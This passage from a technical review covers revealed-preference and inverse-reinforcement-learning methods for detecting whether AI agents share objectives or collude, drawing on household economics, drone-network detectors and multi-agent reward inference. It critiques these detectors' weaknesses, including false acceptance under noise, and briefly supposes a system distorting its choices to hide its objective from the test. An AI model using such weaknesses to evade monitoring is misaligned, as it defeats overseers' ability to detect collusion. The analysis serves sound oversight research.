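The third row covers the case where A got 2 batches on day 2. A's day 2 bundle would then have cost 7 on day 1, when A's actual bundle cost 6, so $r^A_{12}$ can be 0. In the fourth row, A got at most 1.5 batches on day 2. Its day 2 bundle would then have cost at most 6 on day 1, so $r^A_{12}$ must be 1. The last constraint then requires A's day 2 bundle to have cost no more that day than (0, 3) would have, which is 3. But A's 3 hours alone cost 6, so no split works. The observer had to assign 10.5 of the 12 units before the test could reject.

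The assigned amounts can sometimes reveal a contradiction without a search. In an example by Cherchye and colleagues, a couple buys 8 units on each of two days, and the observer can assign 6 of them. The wife's assigned goods on day 1 cost 12. The most she could have got on day 2, which is everything not assigned to her husband, would have cost 11 at day 1 prices. She therefore prefers her day 1 bundle, however the rest was divided. But her assigned goods on day 2 cost 9, and the most she could have got on day 1 would have cost 8 at day 2 prices, so she also prefers her day 2 bundle, which is a contradiction. The argument still works if the couple shared the unassigned goods.

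An analyst can use the same program to find the highest and lowest share of spending each member could have had. Unlike member weights, these limits don't depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility. Cherchye and colleagues construct a three-day record with no assigned goods where the two limits are almost equal. One member must account for nearly all the spending on day 1, the other for nearly all of it on day 2, and each for about half on day 3. But an analyst can't tell from the data which member is which.

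### How hard the test is to compute

For two members and eight observations, the program has 112 yes-or-no variables, one for each member and ordered pair of observations. Standard solvers can handle such programs but aren't guaranteed to finish quickly. A direct search for the general condition is far larger. Whenever the household rejected an affordable bundle, at least one member must prefer the bundle it bought instead, so the search has to consider the possibilities that the first member did, the second did, or both did. Cherchye and colleagues (2009) give an upper limit of $3^{N^2}$ combinations for $N$ observations, or about $3\times10^{30}$ for eight.

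Checking GARP on the totals first reduces the work. Only days involved in a GARP violation there can cause a failure, so the program can drop the others. *Nonparametric tests of collectively rational consumption behavior* (2008) extends the integer-programming approach to allow for measurement error and imperfect choices.

A large search space doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since there may be a shortcut. But one simple version is provably hard. Suppose that each day one of two members gets everything, and the observer asks whether the days can be divided between them so that both satisfy GARP. Any network of one-way arrows between points can be turned into such a record. Each point becomes a day with its own good, and the household buys one unit of that good at a price of 1. Every other good costs ½ that day if an arrow leads to its point and 2 if not. The arrows are then exactly the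 revealed preferences, so dividing the days is the same as splitting the points into two groups with no loop inside either. Graph theorists have shown that this problem is NP-complete. (The translation is derived here. It doesn't settle how hard the program with partly known private bundles is.)

### Russian couples

The 2009 study used the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey, which follows the same dwellings over time. The sample included 148 couples and 108 people living alone, all employed and without children at home. Each household had eight observations between 1994 and 2003, covering 21 non-durable goods from bread to rent. Cherchye and colleagues tested each household separately, so they didn't have to assume that different people have the same tastes.

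All 108 single people satisfied GARP, but only 117 of the 148 couples (79 per cent) did when each couple was treated as a single buyer. All 148 couples passed the general collective test. Cherchye and colleagues conclude that the collective model describes couples better, and they interpret the 31 couples' violations of GARP as shifts in bargaining power.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The 117 couples who passed as single buyers were certain to pass the collective test too. Among the other 31, 21 had only two observations left after the irrelevant ones were dropped, which is too few to refute the model for a couple. That left only ten of the 148 couples who could still have failed.

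Cherchye and colleagues also tried stricter versions that guarantee each partner a minimum share of spending. In the version they tested, one partner gets exactly the minimum share of every good in each observation and the other gets the rest, though the partners can swap roles between observations. Any couple that passes fits the collective model, but a couple that fails might still fit it with a different split. To measure the test's power, they simulated random purchases on each couple's budgets, with about as many zero purchases as in the real data.

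| Minimum share for each partner | Real couples that fail | Random couples that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as a single buyer) | 31 (20.9%) | 12.63% |
| 49% | 16 (10.8%) | 10.17% |
| 45% | 1 (0.7%) | 4.05% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.15% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.77% |
| None | 0 | 0.05% |

With no minimum share, random purchases fail about once in 2,000 tries. The general collective model must reject even fewer, because it accepts some records that fail this version. Cherchye and colleagues put more weight on the chance that at least one of the 148 random couples fails, which is 7.5 per cent with no minimum share and 96.3 per cent with a minimum of 40 per cent. Using this chance is reasonable for a claim about all the couples at once. However, 40 per cent was the strictest minimum on their list that every real couple met, so the hypothesis depended partly on the data.

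The first row is more surprising, because real couples violated the single-buyer model more often than randomly generated purchases did. Spending that shifts between two people's tastes could explain this, but so could errors in the data, since each survey round covers one week and the study used average regional prices. However, all 108 single people in the same survey passed. If random purchases by single people failed as often as random purchases by couples, the chance of all 108 passing at random would be less than one in two million. The study doesn't report the random failure rate for single people, whose budgets may have made the test easier to pass. Even so, the contrast between couples and single people is stronger evidence against the single-buyer model than the perfect collective score is for the collective model.

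Cherchye and colleagues also let the shares change only where a couple's purchases began to violate GARP. With no minimum share, every couple passed, while about 10 per cent of random records failed. But they chose the dates of the shifts from the same purchases they then tested. A couple with a single shift can't fail, because the observer can assign everything to one partner before the shift and to the other after it.

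Better information about who consumed what would be a sounder way to increase the tests' power. In *Collective Household Consumption Behavior*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2010) use the Russian survey again to test three special models, in which all goods are shared, all are private, or some are shared and others private. Most couples' records fit these models, and adding the amounts known to have been consumed by a particular partner made the tests significantly more powerful.

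### Who receives the child benefit

The income-pooling test, which moves money between members while keeping the total the same, is hard to carry out on families. If a wife earns more, she may also have less time to cook, so the household's spending could change even if the couple pools all its income. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, instead use a policy change from the late 1970s, when the British government transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. If a couple pools its income and has a fixed objective, its spending shouldn't depend on who receives the money.

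Using the Family Expenditure Survey, Lundberg and colleagues found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing at the time of the reform. Clothing suits this test because it is easy to tell who it is for. But a before-and-after comparison could also pick up a change in fashion or prices. Later work on household-level data helps answer this objection because it found similar shifts across a wider range of goods among families with children, but not among married couples without children, whom the reform didn't affect.

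These findings are strong evidence against a shared budget with fixed weights. They don't show whether couples bargain efficiently, with weights that depend on who receives the money, or keep their money separate. The shift towards children's clothing also doesn't prove that mothers care more about their children. If each parent controls their own money and the mother buys the children's clothes, paying her more could raise that spending even if both parents care equally. People may also treat money labelled as child benefit differently from other income.

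Pollak, who co-wrote the 1997 study, later argued that non-labour income had received more attention than its importance in family budgets warranted because researchers used it to test the single-buyer model.

### What carries over to AI agents

If a log records every agent's purchases and each agent uses only what it buys, the observer can check GARP for each agent without an integer program. An operator can also collect far more than eight observations and choose prices so that the budgets cross. The low power of the Russian tests is therefore no reason to expect tests on agents to have low power.

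A log shows who bought something, but the buyer isn't always the one who benefited. If one agent buys a batch of data, cleans it and passes it to another, assigning the whole batch to the buyer would be a mistake. The observer could instead assign only purchases whose results never left the buyer's own workspace, treat those as the buyer's minimum share, and let the program divide the rest. As with households, not knowing who benefited from the rest makes the test less powerful.

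The problem is worse if several agents use one account and the supplier reports only the total. Ten agents can fail the collective test only if the record covers at least eleven goods and eleven observations, so ten agents that buy only computing time and data can never fail it, however long the record is. Giving each agent separate credentials is an easy way to avoid this.

Household economists also already know that the couple live together and share at least some expenses, so they can reasonably read contradictory totals as a sign of bargaining. An observer of AI agents may still be trying to find out whether the agents form a group at all. In that case, contradictory totals could simply mean that unrelated agents' budgets changed.

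The comparison with people living alone works better for agents, because an operator can run the same agent by itself and then in the group. The Russian study had to compare couples with different people who were single. Cherchye and colleagues suggest something similar for widows and widowers, whose purchases could be combined with those they made as part of a couple. If an agent's choices satisfy GARP alone and in the group, but not when the two records are combined, its apparent preferences changed in the group, which the changing-weights hypothesis assumes doesn't happen.

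## Simulated radar and drone networks with known objectives

Nobody knows what objective a real couple has, so researchers could not check the conclusions of the household studies against it. In a simulation, they can set the objective, generate choices from it and see whether the test finds it. Snow and Krishnamurthy have done this for networks of radars and of drones. The radars are observed in one series of papers and observe the drones in the other.

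| | Who observes | Price vector | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar papers, 2022 and 2023 | A target that several radars are tracking | How erratically the target moves | How precisely each radar measures |
| Drone papers, 2025 | A radar that is tracking several drones | How precisely the radar measures | How much each drone manoeuvres |

In 2022, they and Sadler assumed that the target could read the radars' signals exactly. The 2023 paper added measurement noise, and the 2025 paper applied the same method to drones. Every version uses the same inequalities, since they involve only prices and quantities. The simulations impose a linear shared budget of 1.

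### A detector for noisy measurements

Even a small measurement error can make a consistent record violate GARP. Suppose the observer measures $\tilde x^i_t=x^i_t+\varepsilon^i_t$, the true bundle plus a random error, and knows how the errors are distributed. The detector in Snow and Krishnamurthy's 2025 paper then tests, in four steps, whether errors with that distribution could explain the violations.

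1. For each agent, find the smallest number $\Phi^i\ge0$ for which the changing-weights inequalities have a solution after the observer loosens them to
$$u^i_s\ \le\ u^i_t+\lambda^i_t\,\bigl[\,p_t\cdot(\tilde x^i_s-\tilde x^i_t)+\Phi^i\,\bigr]\qquad\text{for all } s,t.$$
Call the largest of these numbers $\Phi^*$.
2. Simulate the measurement errors many times. Each time, record the most that they could have distorted any cost comparison, which is
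$$\Psi=\max_{i}\,\max_{s\ne t}\ p_t\cdot(\varepsilon^i_t-\varepsilon^i_s).$$
3. Calculate the share of simulations in which $\Psi$ is larger than $\Phi^*$.
4. Declare the group coordinated if this share is above a threshold $\gamma$, and uncoordinated otherwise.

The relaxation $\Phi^i$ is an amount of money, and a rejected bundle counts as evidence of a preference only if it would have been cheaper by at least that amount. The agent that bought (0, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 0) at prices (2, 1) could have saved 3 each day by choosing the other bundle, so its relaxation is 3. Afriat's efficiency index measures this possible saving as a fraction of spending.

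The first step isn't a linear program, because its inequalities contain the product of two unknowns, $\lambda^i_t$ and $\Phi^i$. The inequalities become linear once $\Phi^i$ is fixed, so Krishnamurthy uses a line search, which tries one value of $\Phi^i$ after another until it finds the smallest that works.

### What the threshold guarantees

The detector's null hypothesis is that the group is coordinated, and the theorem in the 2025 paper bounds the chance of rejecting a coordinated group by $\gamma$. If the true bundles satisfy the original inequalities, replacing them with the measured ones changes each cost comparison by at most $\Psi$. Relaxing the inequalities by $\Psi$ is therefore always enough, so the smallest sufficient relaxation, $\Phi^*$, is at most $\Psi$. The detector rejects only when $\Phi^*$ is in the top $\gamma$ of the simulated distribution. The actual $\Psi$ must then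 be there too, which happens with probability $\gamma$.

False acceptance has no such bound. Suppose the observer records the failing agent's two purchases and knows that each measured quantity has an independent, normally distributed error. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector accepts the record once the standard deviation of the errors exceeds about 0.48, roughly a sixth of the 3 units the agent bought each day. If two consistent agents, measured with the same noise, join the group, that figure falls to about 0.40. The failing agent's purchases are as contradictory as before, but the detector allows for more noise because $\Psi$ is now the worst distortion among three agents instead of one. (These figures are calculated here from the detector's definition.) More observations also raise this allowance, although they give an inconsistent agent more chances to contradict itself.

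Accepting the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence of coordination, especially when the measurements are poor. An investigator trying to show that agents are colluding would normally start from the null hypothesis that they are not, and look for evidence to reject it.

Snow and Krishnamurthy call the detector optimal because it minimises false rejections, but their proof compares it only with detectors that use a larger relaxation than necessary. A detector that always classified the group as coordinated would never make a false rejection.

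Snow and Krishnamurthy's 2023 paper made a stronger claim, that a group is coordinated if and only if each agent's relaxation is no larger than the distortion in its measurements. Krishnamurthy's monograph makes the same claim for a single agent. The claim is false because one large measurement error can hide an inconsistency. If the observer mistakenly adds 3 hours to the failing agent's first purchase, the record becomes (3, 3) and (3, 0), which satisfies GARP. The relaxation is then 0, which is less than the distortion of 3, but the agent's actual choices are still inconsistent. The 2025 drone paper claims only that coordination implies a relaxation no larger than the distortion, which is true and is enough for the bound on false rejection.

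An observer who sets the prices can try to reduce false acceptances. Krishnamurthy describes a way to do this for a single agent. The method starts from some set of prices, nudges them all at random, and estimates how often the detector would accept agents that violate GARP. It compares this rate with the rate for the opposite nudge, then moves the prices in the direction that gives fewer false acceptances. Each step needs only two estimates, however many prices there are. However, the method may settle on prices that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. When the observer runs it in simulation, the result also depends on which kind of GARP-violating agent is used.

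### Three drones with planted objectives

The 2025 detection experiment has three drones, each choosing two quantities, and ten observations. Both prices are drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.1 each time. The drones have equal, fixed weights, and their planted utilities for quantities $a$ and $b$ are

$$f^1=a\,b,\qquad f^2=a+b,\qquad f^3=\sqrt a\;b.$$

The first two are the determinant and the trace of a matrix that describes how unpredictably the drone moves. The researchers generate the drones' choices, add normally distributed noise, and estimate the distribution of $\Psi$ from 500 simulations. They repeat the whole experiment 300 times.

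The share calculated in the third step is 1 for the coordinated drones at every noise level tested. For a comparison group that chooses at random, the share rises with the noise, so the detector becomes more likely to accept that group. The paper plots the average share and its spread, but doesn't report how often random drones would pass at a given threshold.

Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting $\gamma$ very close to 1 when there is little noise, because the coordinated drones would still pass and fewer random ones would. The theorem then offers almost no protection, since with $\gamma=0.99$ the detector could reject up to 99 per cent of coordinated groups without violating it. An observer would have to trust that real drones score as well as simulated ones whose objectives the researchers chose.

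The planted objectives also don't meet the paper's definition, which requires each utility to be concave. Doubling both of a drone's quantities multiplies $f^1$ by 4 and $f^3$ by about 2.8, but a concave function that starts at zero can at most double. The 2023 paper used the same three formulas, but its definition of coordination required utilities only to be increasing.

This changes how the coordinated group allocates its budget. The first and third drones get more from each extra unit of budget than from the one before, so the weighted sum is highest when one drone gets everything. At prices of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the possibilities compare as follows.

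| How the drones divide the budget | Sum of the three utilities |
|---|---|
| All to drone 1 | 0.63 |
| All to drone 2 | 2.00 |
| All to drone 3 | 0.68 |
| A third to each | 0.87 |

Drone 1 gets the whole budget only when both prices are below 0.25, which happens in about 2 per cent of draws. Otherwise, drone 2 gets the whole budget and spends it on whichever quantity is cheaper. Drone 3 never gets anything. In about four out of five records of ten observations, drones 1 and 3 would therefore never manoeuvre. These results are derived here from the printed formulas and equal weights. The papers' lemma on positive weights assumes that every member gets something, so these allocations also violate its assumption.

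The noise-free record would still pass the test, because a group that maximises a weighted sum passes whether or not the utilities are concave. But one drone then makes nearly all the choices, so the experiment hardly tests whether the detector can recognise a group that balances several objectives.

It also makes the reconstructed utilities difficult to interpret. Snow and Krishnamurthy reconstruct a utility for each drone from the noise-free record and report that the structure of all three "can be recovered accurately". If the simulation found the true maximum, drone 3's record would be all zeros, and no method could learn its utility from that record. Any resemblance between its reconstructed and true utilities would come from the prices and the solver's choice among the many functions that fit. If the simulation stopped at some other point, where all three drones manoeuvre, the group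 wasn't maximising the planted objective.

Another warning sign in the 2023 results is that the share for coordinated radars fell to zero as the noise disappeared. Snow and Krishnamurthy called this somewhat counterintuitive and suggested that $\Psi$ shrinks faster than the relaxation. But their own argument rules that out, because for a coordinated group the relaxation is never larger than $\Psi$. The share should therefore average at least one half at any noise level. Either the simulated radars didn't satisfy the inequalities before the noise was added, or the solver missed the smallest relaxation. The 2025 result, a constant 1, is consistent with the theorem.

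### A comparison group that chooses at random

The simulated uncoordinated drones choose each quantity uniformly at random between 0 and 1, without regard to prices. Besides lacking coordination, they have no goals, so their choices often contradict each other, and they don't keep to the budget. They spend 1.8 on average, while the coordinated drones always spend exactly 1, so an observer could tell the two groups apart by their total spending alone.

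A more informative comparison would use drones that each pursue a goal on a separate budget. Their true choices satisfy the changing-weights inequalities, as a coordinated group's do, so the theorem's bound on false rejection applies to them too. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector would declare at least 95 per cent of such groups coordinated. Choosing different prices wouldn't help, because independent drones that each pursue a consistent goal satisfy the inequalities at any prices.

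The experiment therefore shows that the detector can distinguish purposeful from random behaviour when the noise is small. It provides no evidence that the detector can distinguish joint from individual optimisation, which is what an observer worried about a drone swarm would want to know.

For groups with fixed weights and concave utilities, the observer can build a stricter detector by giving all members the same multiplier in each observation and using a single relaxation for the whole group. The other steps stay the same. The proof still holds because replacing true bundles with measured ones distorts the cost comparisons by no more than before. This version would also reject many independent drones, for example when their separate budgets rise and fall in different patterns, though some would still pass, as they do without noise. A useful simulation would give all the drones concave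 utilities, give one group a shared budget and the other separate budgets that vary, and report how often each group passes.

The agents in all these simulations ignore the observer, but a system that knows about the test may distort its choices to hide its objective.

### Estimating the utilities despite the noise

When the measurements are noisy, usually no utilities fit the record exactly. The ordinary approach finds the utility numbers and multipliers that satisfy the inequalities with the smallest relaxation, then builds utilities from them with Afriat's formula. Snow and Krishnamurthy worry that this may work well on average but occasionally produce a very misleading estimate. They propose a *distributionally robust* estimate, which is designed for the worst case among data distributions close to the observed one.

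Let $h(u,\lambda;x)$ be the smallest relaxation with which given utility numbers $u$ and multipliers $\lambda$ fit a dataset $x$. The robust estimate solves

$$\min_{u,\lambda}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\bigl[h(u,\lambda;x)\bigr],$$

where $Q$ ranges over all distributions within a chosen radius of the observed data. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Since the observer has only one noisy dataset, $Q$ can be any distribution of datasets whose average distance from that one is within the radius.

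The computer can't check every nearby dataset, so it builds a list. It fits the utility numbers and multipliers to the datasets on the list, searches for the dataset that violates the fit most, adds it to the list and fits again. It stops when the worst violation is below a chosen tolerance. The theoretical limit on the number of rounds is on the order of $10^{33}$ for three agents, five observations and a tolerance of 0.1, but in the simulations the procedure stopped within ten rounds on average.

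To compare the two approaches, the researchers generated five observations of three drones, with a radius of 0.2, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They measured error as the distance between the best choices under the true utilities and the best choices under the estimated ones.

| Noise variance | Average error, ordinary | Average error, robust | Worst-case error, ordinary | Worst-case error, robust |
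|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.96 | 5.16 | 6.48 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 5.10 | 6.53 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 5.97 | 5.17 | 6.51 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 6.03 | 5.15 | 6.45 | 5.77 |

In Snow and Krishnamurthy's results, the robust method reduces the average error by 13 to 15 per cent and the worst-case error by 11 to 12 per cent compared with the ordinary method. It therefore helps a little more on average than in the worst case, which it was designed for. Snow and Krishnamurthy nevertheless conclude that it performs about as well as the ordinary method on average and significantly better in the worst case.

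Oddly, the errors also don't grow with the noise. The variance is six times as large in the last row as in the first, but both methods do about as well in the last row as in the first. Most of the error must therefore have another source, perhaps the many different utilities that fit five observations.

The mathematics gives another reason to doubt that hedging against noise produced the improvement. Written out, the relaxation is

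$$h(u,\lambda;x)=\max_{i,s,t}\ \Bigl[\frac{u^i_s-u^i_t}{\lambda^i_t}-p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)\Bigr].$$

The utility numbers and multipliers appear only in the first term and the data only in the second, so an error in the data shifts each inequality by an amount that depends only on prices. No choice of utilities makes the inequalities less sensitive to that error. If quantities could be arbitrarily large, the robust problem would be the ordinary problem plus a constant, equal to the radius times the length of the longest price vector, and both methods would have the same best solutions. (We derived this reduction from the paper's formulas.) The paper assumes bounded noise, which leaves some room for a difference, but the simulated noise is normally distributed and therefore unbounded. The improvement may only reflect which of several equally good solutions each solver returned.

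Both methods also seem to predict badly. At the prices used in the detection experiment, a budget of 1 buys about 2.4 units of a single quantity on average and never more than 10, so an error of 5 or 6 is very large. The paper gives no baseline, such as the error from a guess that ignores the data. Its printed formula for the error also evaluates all three utilities at one common bundle, although the drones choose separate bundles. Even a small error on this measure wouldn't guarantee a good forecast of how the drones divide a budget among themselves.

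## Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning for behaviour over time

The tests so far treat each observation as a separate choice. But an agent that empties a supplier's stock today, or trains on data it bought yesterday, changes what it can do tomorrow. Researchers usually model this kind of behaviour as a *Markov game*, which is always in some *state* that contains everything about the past that matters for the future. At each step, every agent picks an action and gets its own reward, and the state and the joint action together determine how likely each next state is. A reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An agent's *policy* $\pi^i$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In multi-agent IRL, the observer records states and actions and tries to infer the rewards.

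### Assuming how agents settle on joint behaviour

An agent's best action depends on what the others will do, so rewards alone don't predict behaviour. The observer has to assume a rule that connects the two. Under full cooperation, the joint policy maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Many recent methods assume a noisy best response instead:

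$$\pi^i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\bigl(\beta\,Q^i(s,a)\bigr).$$

Here $Q^i(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that agent $i$ expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over what the others do. An agent with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks its best action, while one with $\beta=0$ picks at random. (The usual version also adds a small bonus for randomness to the rewards.) When all the agents respond to each other this way, they are in a *quantal response equilibrium*.

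The choice of rule can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two programs share a server, and each runs either slow or fast in every round. Running fast adds an unknown amount $b$ to a program's own payoff and subtracts 2 from the other's.

| Rewards to A, B | B runs slow | B runs fast |
|---|---|---|
| A runs slow | 0, 0 | −2, $b$ |
| A runs fast | $b$, −2 | $b-2$, $b-2$ |

The observer sees each program run fast in 27 per cent of rounds, independently of the other, and knows that $\beta=1$. The logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.27/0.73)$, is about −1. If each program responds noisily to its own reward, then $b=-1$, so running fast lowers that program's reward. If the pair noisily maximises the sum of their rewards, each fast run adds $b-2$ to that sum, so $b=1$ and running fast raises the program's own reward. Both models predict exactly the recorded frequencies, but their predictions differ for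 separate servers, where neither program can slow the other down. There, self-interested programs would still run fast 27 per cent of the time, and cooperative ones 73 per cent.

A group revealed-preference test puts its model at risk, because some purchase records fail it. The noisy best-response model can't fail in this way when the observer sees only one group. Take any policies that give every action some probability, and let each agent's reward be

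$$r^i(s,a)=\tfrac1\beta\log\pi^i(a\mid s).$$

With these rewards and the bonus for randomness, every state has a future value of zero, so each agent's policy is its noisy best response. The record therefore fits a group of agents that don't care about each other. Any such record from two agents also fits a pair with a common objective, for any positive member weights, if each responds noisily to the other. Both results are derived here and assume that rewards can be of any size. Only a correlation between the agents' actions within a state could contradict the model, but an unrecorded message could also cause that correlation. An observer who watches one group and reports that its members cooperate is therefore assuming that they do.

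### Which rewards the behaviour can identify

Even with the right rule, different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent receives a reward of $4.5$ for entering a room, $-0.5$ for each further step it stays there, and $-5$ for leaving. These rewards sum to zero when discounted back to the moment of entry, however long the agent stays, so adding them to its existing reward changes none of its choices. Such additions, called *potential-based shaping*, take the form $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ for a move from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\phi$ can be any function of the state.

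Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that essentially the same ambiguity remains in a group, even if the observer knows how much each agent cares about the others. They credit Freihaut and Ramponi with describing the full set of rewards that fit a record of several agents' behaviour, but note that the earlier work did not establish when the rewards can be identified.

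Two agents with the same goal may have very different estimated rewards. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, expect their method to find nearly identical reward functions for every agent when the environment is purely cooperative. Matching estimates would be a convenient sign of a common objective, but the behaviour doesn't guarantee them, because rewards that concern only an agent's own actions would fit it just as well.

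### Algorithms that reproduce the behaviour

In 2019 Yu, Song and Ermon published MA-AIRL, a method that assumes agents make noisy best responses to one another. It learns rewards through adversarial training, in which one network learns to distinguish recorded behaviour from imitations while others learn to produce better imitations. It has become a standard baseline.

Methods like this assume that the agents already know each other's goals, but people who have just met don't, and neither do AI agents from different developers. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) instead models each agent as guessing what its teammate wants. The observer first lists possible reward profiles. At each step of the record, the method updates the probability of each profile according to how well that profile predicts the teammate's latest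 action. It then estimates each agent's reward separately, simulating the teammate according to these changing beliefs.

Wu and colleagues tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A Medic can treat victims and call for help, an Explorer mainly searches, and both must be at the same place to evacuate a victim. They generated 16 records of 25 steps each from known rewards, then tried to recover the weight each agent's reward puts on different parts of the task. The results for the Explorer were as follows.

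| What the Explorer's reward covers | True weight | Medic's true goals assumed | Medic's goals inferred, true profile on the list | Medic's goals inferred, true profile not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a teammate calling for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the relative importance of some parts of the task. The estimates of how much the Explorer cares about its teammate are less encouraging, because in one column it appears to ignore calls for help and in another it appears to care about little else. The Medic's true weight on evacuation was about twenty times its weight on waiting, but the estimates for the two were almost equal. Behaviour was much easier to reproduce, and simulated agents with the recovered rewards searched,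 evacuated and called for help about as often as the originals.

When Wu and colleagues ran the method on the assumption that each teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the estimated weights never converged. Failure to converge can therefore be a sign of a bad assumption, but it does not replace a test with a known error rate.

Haynam and colleagues developed MAMQL, which avoids adversarial training. For each agent, it learns a table or network that estimates $Q^i(s,a)$, averaged over the other agents' actions. This treats the other agents as part of the environment, so an existing single-agent method can fit the estimates to the recorded behaviour. An action's reward is its value minus the discounted value of the next state.

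They tested it on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents can collect gems of their own colour, or earn six times as much by standing on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup together, and both are rewarded when either delivers it. In the driving task, four cars cross an intersection, with a reward of 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision. The table gives the learned policies' average reward.

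| | Gems (each agent) | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Direct multi-agent extension of the single-agent method | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL comes close to the experts in two tasks but earns only about half their reward in the kitchen task. Haynam and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, so some of MAMQL's advantage over them may come from tuning. They also report that MAMQL's estimated rewards were between 3 and 300 times closer to the true ones than the baselines' were. But by their equations, the recorded behaviour determines only the average of each agent's reward over the other agents' actions. A reward for matching a partner's action can have the same average as a reward for the action itself, and the difference between the two is what matters for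 inferring a shared objective.

### Separating an agent's own reward from its concern for others

Villin and Dimitrakakis deal with this ambiguity by watching the same agents in different groups. In a group of $n$ agents, they assume that agent $i$ acts on the reward

$$R^i(s,a)=r^i(s,a^i)+\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r^k(s,a^k).$$

The function $r^i$ is the agent's own reward, and $\alpha_i$ is its *altruism level*. An agent at 0 is selfish, one at 1 gives its partners' average reward the same weight as its own, and one at −1 gives lowering that average the same weight as raising its own reward. Each agent's own reward depends only on the state and its own action, so an agent can help a partner only by steering the game towards states where the partner does well.

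If every agent's level is $n-1$, they all maximise the plain sum of own rewards, which is a common objective with equal weights. A pair can also have a common objective with unequal weights, whenever both levels are positive and multiply to 1. For example, if A's level is 2 and B's is ½, A maximises $r^A+2r^B$ and B maximises exactly half of that. If both levels are ½, each agent cares about the other, but they don't share an objective. (This condition is derived here from the model.)

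The server example shows why regrouping helps. If the program's altruism level is $\alpha$, the observed odds require only that $b-2\alpha=-1$, which many pairs of values satisfy. The observer can separate them by giving the program a new partner that loses 4 when the program runs fast. If the program still runs fast 27 per cent of the time, then $\alpha=0$ and $b=-1$. If it runs fast only about 5 per cent of the time (log odds of −3), then $\alpha=1$ and $b=1$. This calculation requires knowing how much each partner loses, which the full method infers from the partners' own behaviour.

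For Markov games in general, Villin and Dimitrakakis give a condition on how different the groups have to be. Let $T^g_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities that an agent faces when it takes action $a$ in group $g$, and $T^h_a$ the same for group $h$. With $m$ actions and $|S|$ states, they require

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma T^g_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^h_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma T^g_{a_m} & I-\gamma T^h_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

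Roughly, an agent's actions must have sufficiently different consequences with different partners. The main theorem states that if this holds for every agent in two of its groups, the observer can identify the altruism levels exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. One extra agent and three groups are enough for every agent to appear in at least two groups.

The theorem also requires that the partners want something for themselves. Suppose A works with B and then with C, and B and C have zero reward of their own in every state. A's altruism level then has no effect on its behaviour in any group, so it cannot be inferred from any record. The rank condition can still hold, for instance if B likes to help A and C likes to obstruct it. (This counterexample is derived here.) In practice, an observer learns little about an agent's altruism by watching it with partners it can neither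 help nor harm.

An altruism level is also a kind of member weight, so it depends on the units of each agent's own reward. The model fixes those units by assuming that all agents have the same $\beta$. If B is twice as consistent as A, the method will overestimate B's rewards by a factor of 2. Its estimate of A's altruism level will then be half the true value, and its estimate of B's will be double. The product of the two levels stays the same, so an observer can still ask whether the pair shares an objective.

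### How the inference works

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods, which start from a prior distribution over rewards and altruism levels and update it using the recorded behaviour. The direct method takes a candidate set of rewards, computes the quantal response equilibrium for each group, and calculates how probable the recorded actions are under it. This method is slow because it has to compute so many equilibria.

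Their preferred method has two steps. It first estimates each group's policies from the recorded actions, without any assumption about rewards. It then scores each candidate set of rewards by how close those policies come to being optimal, giving it a probability proportional to its prior times $e^{-c\Delta}$. The constant $c$ says how strictly the agents optimise, and the gap $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta=\max_i\sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\sigma^i(\cdot\mid s)\bigr),$$

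where $\sigma^i$ is agent $i$'s noisy best response to the others' estimated policies and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two probability distributions are. An alternative gap measures the most that any agent could gain by switching policy.

Like the relaxation in the noisy revealed-preference tests, the gap measures how far the behaviour is from fitting a model. Villin and Dimitrakakis use it to rank rewards, but an observer could also use it to test the model. With a single group, there are always rewards that bring the gap to zero. With several groups, the same own rewards and altruism levels have to explain the behaviour in all of them, so a gap that stays large would be evidence against the model.

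### Experiments with random games and a kitchen

Their main benchmark uses randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents play in all four possible groups of three. Each method gets 200 records of 1,000 steps, which the multi-group methods split evenly between the groups. The table shows squared errors, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
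|---|---|---|
| Two-step method, gap from noisy best response | 0.024 | 0.352 |
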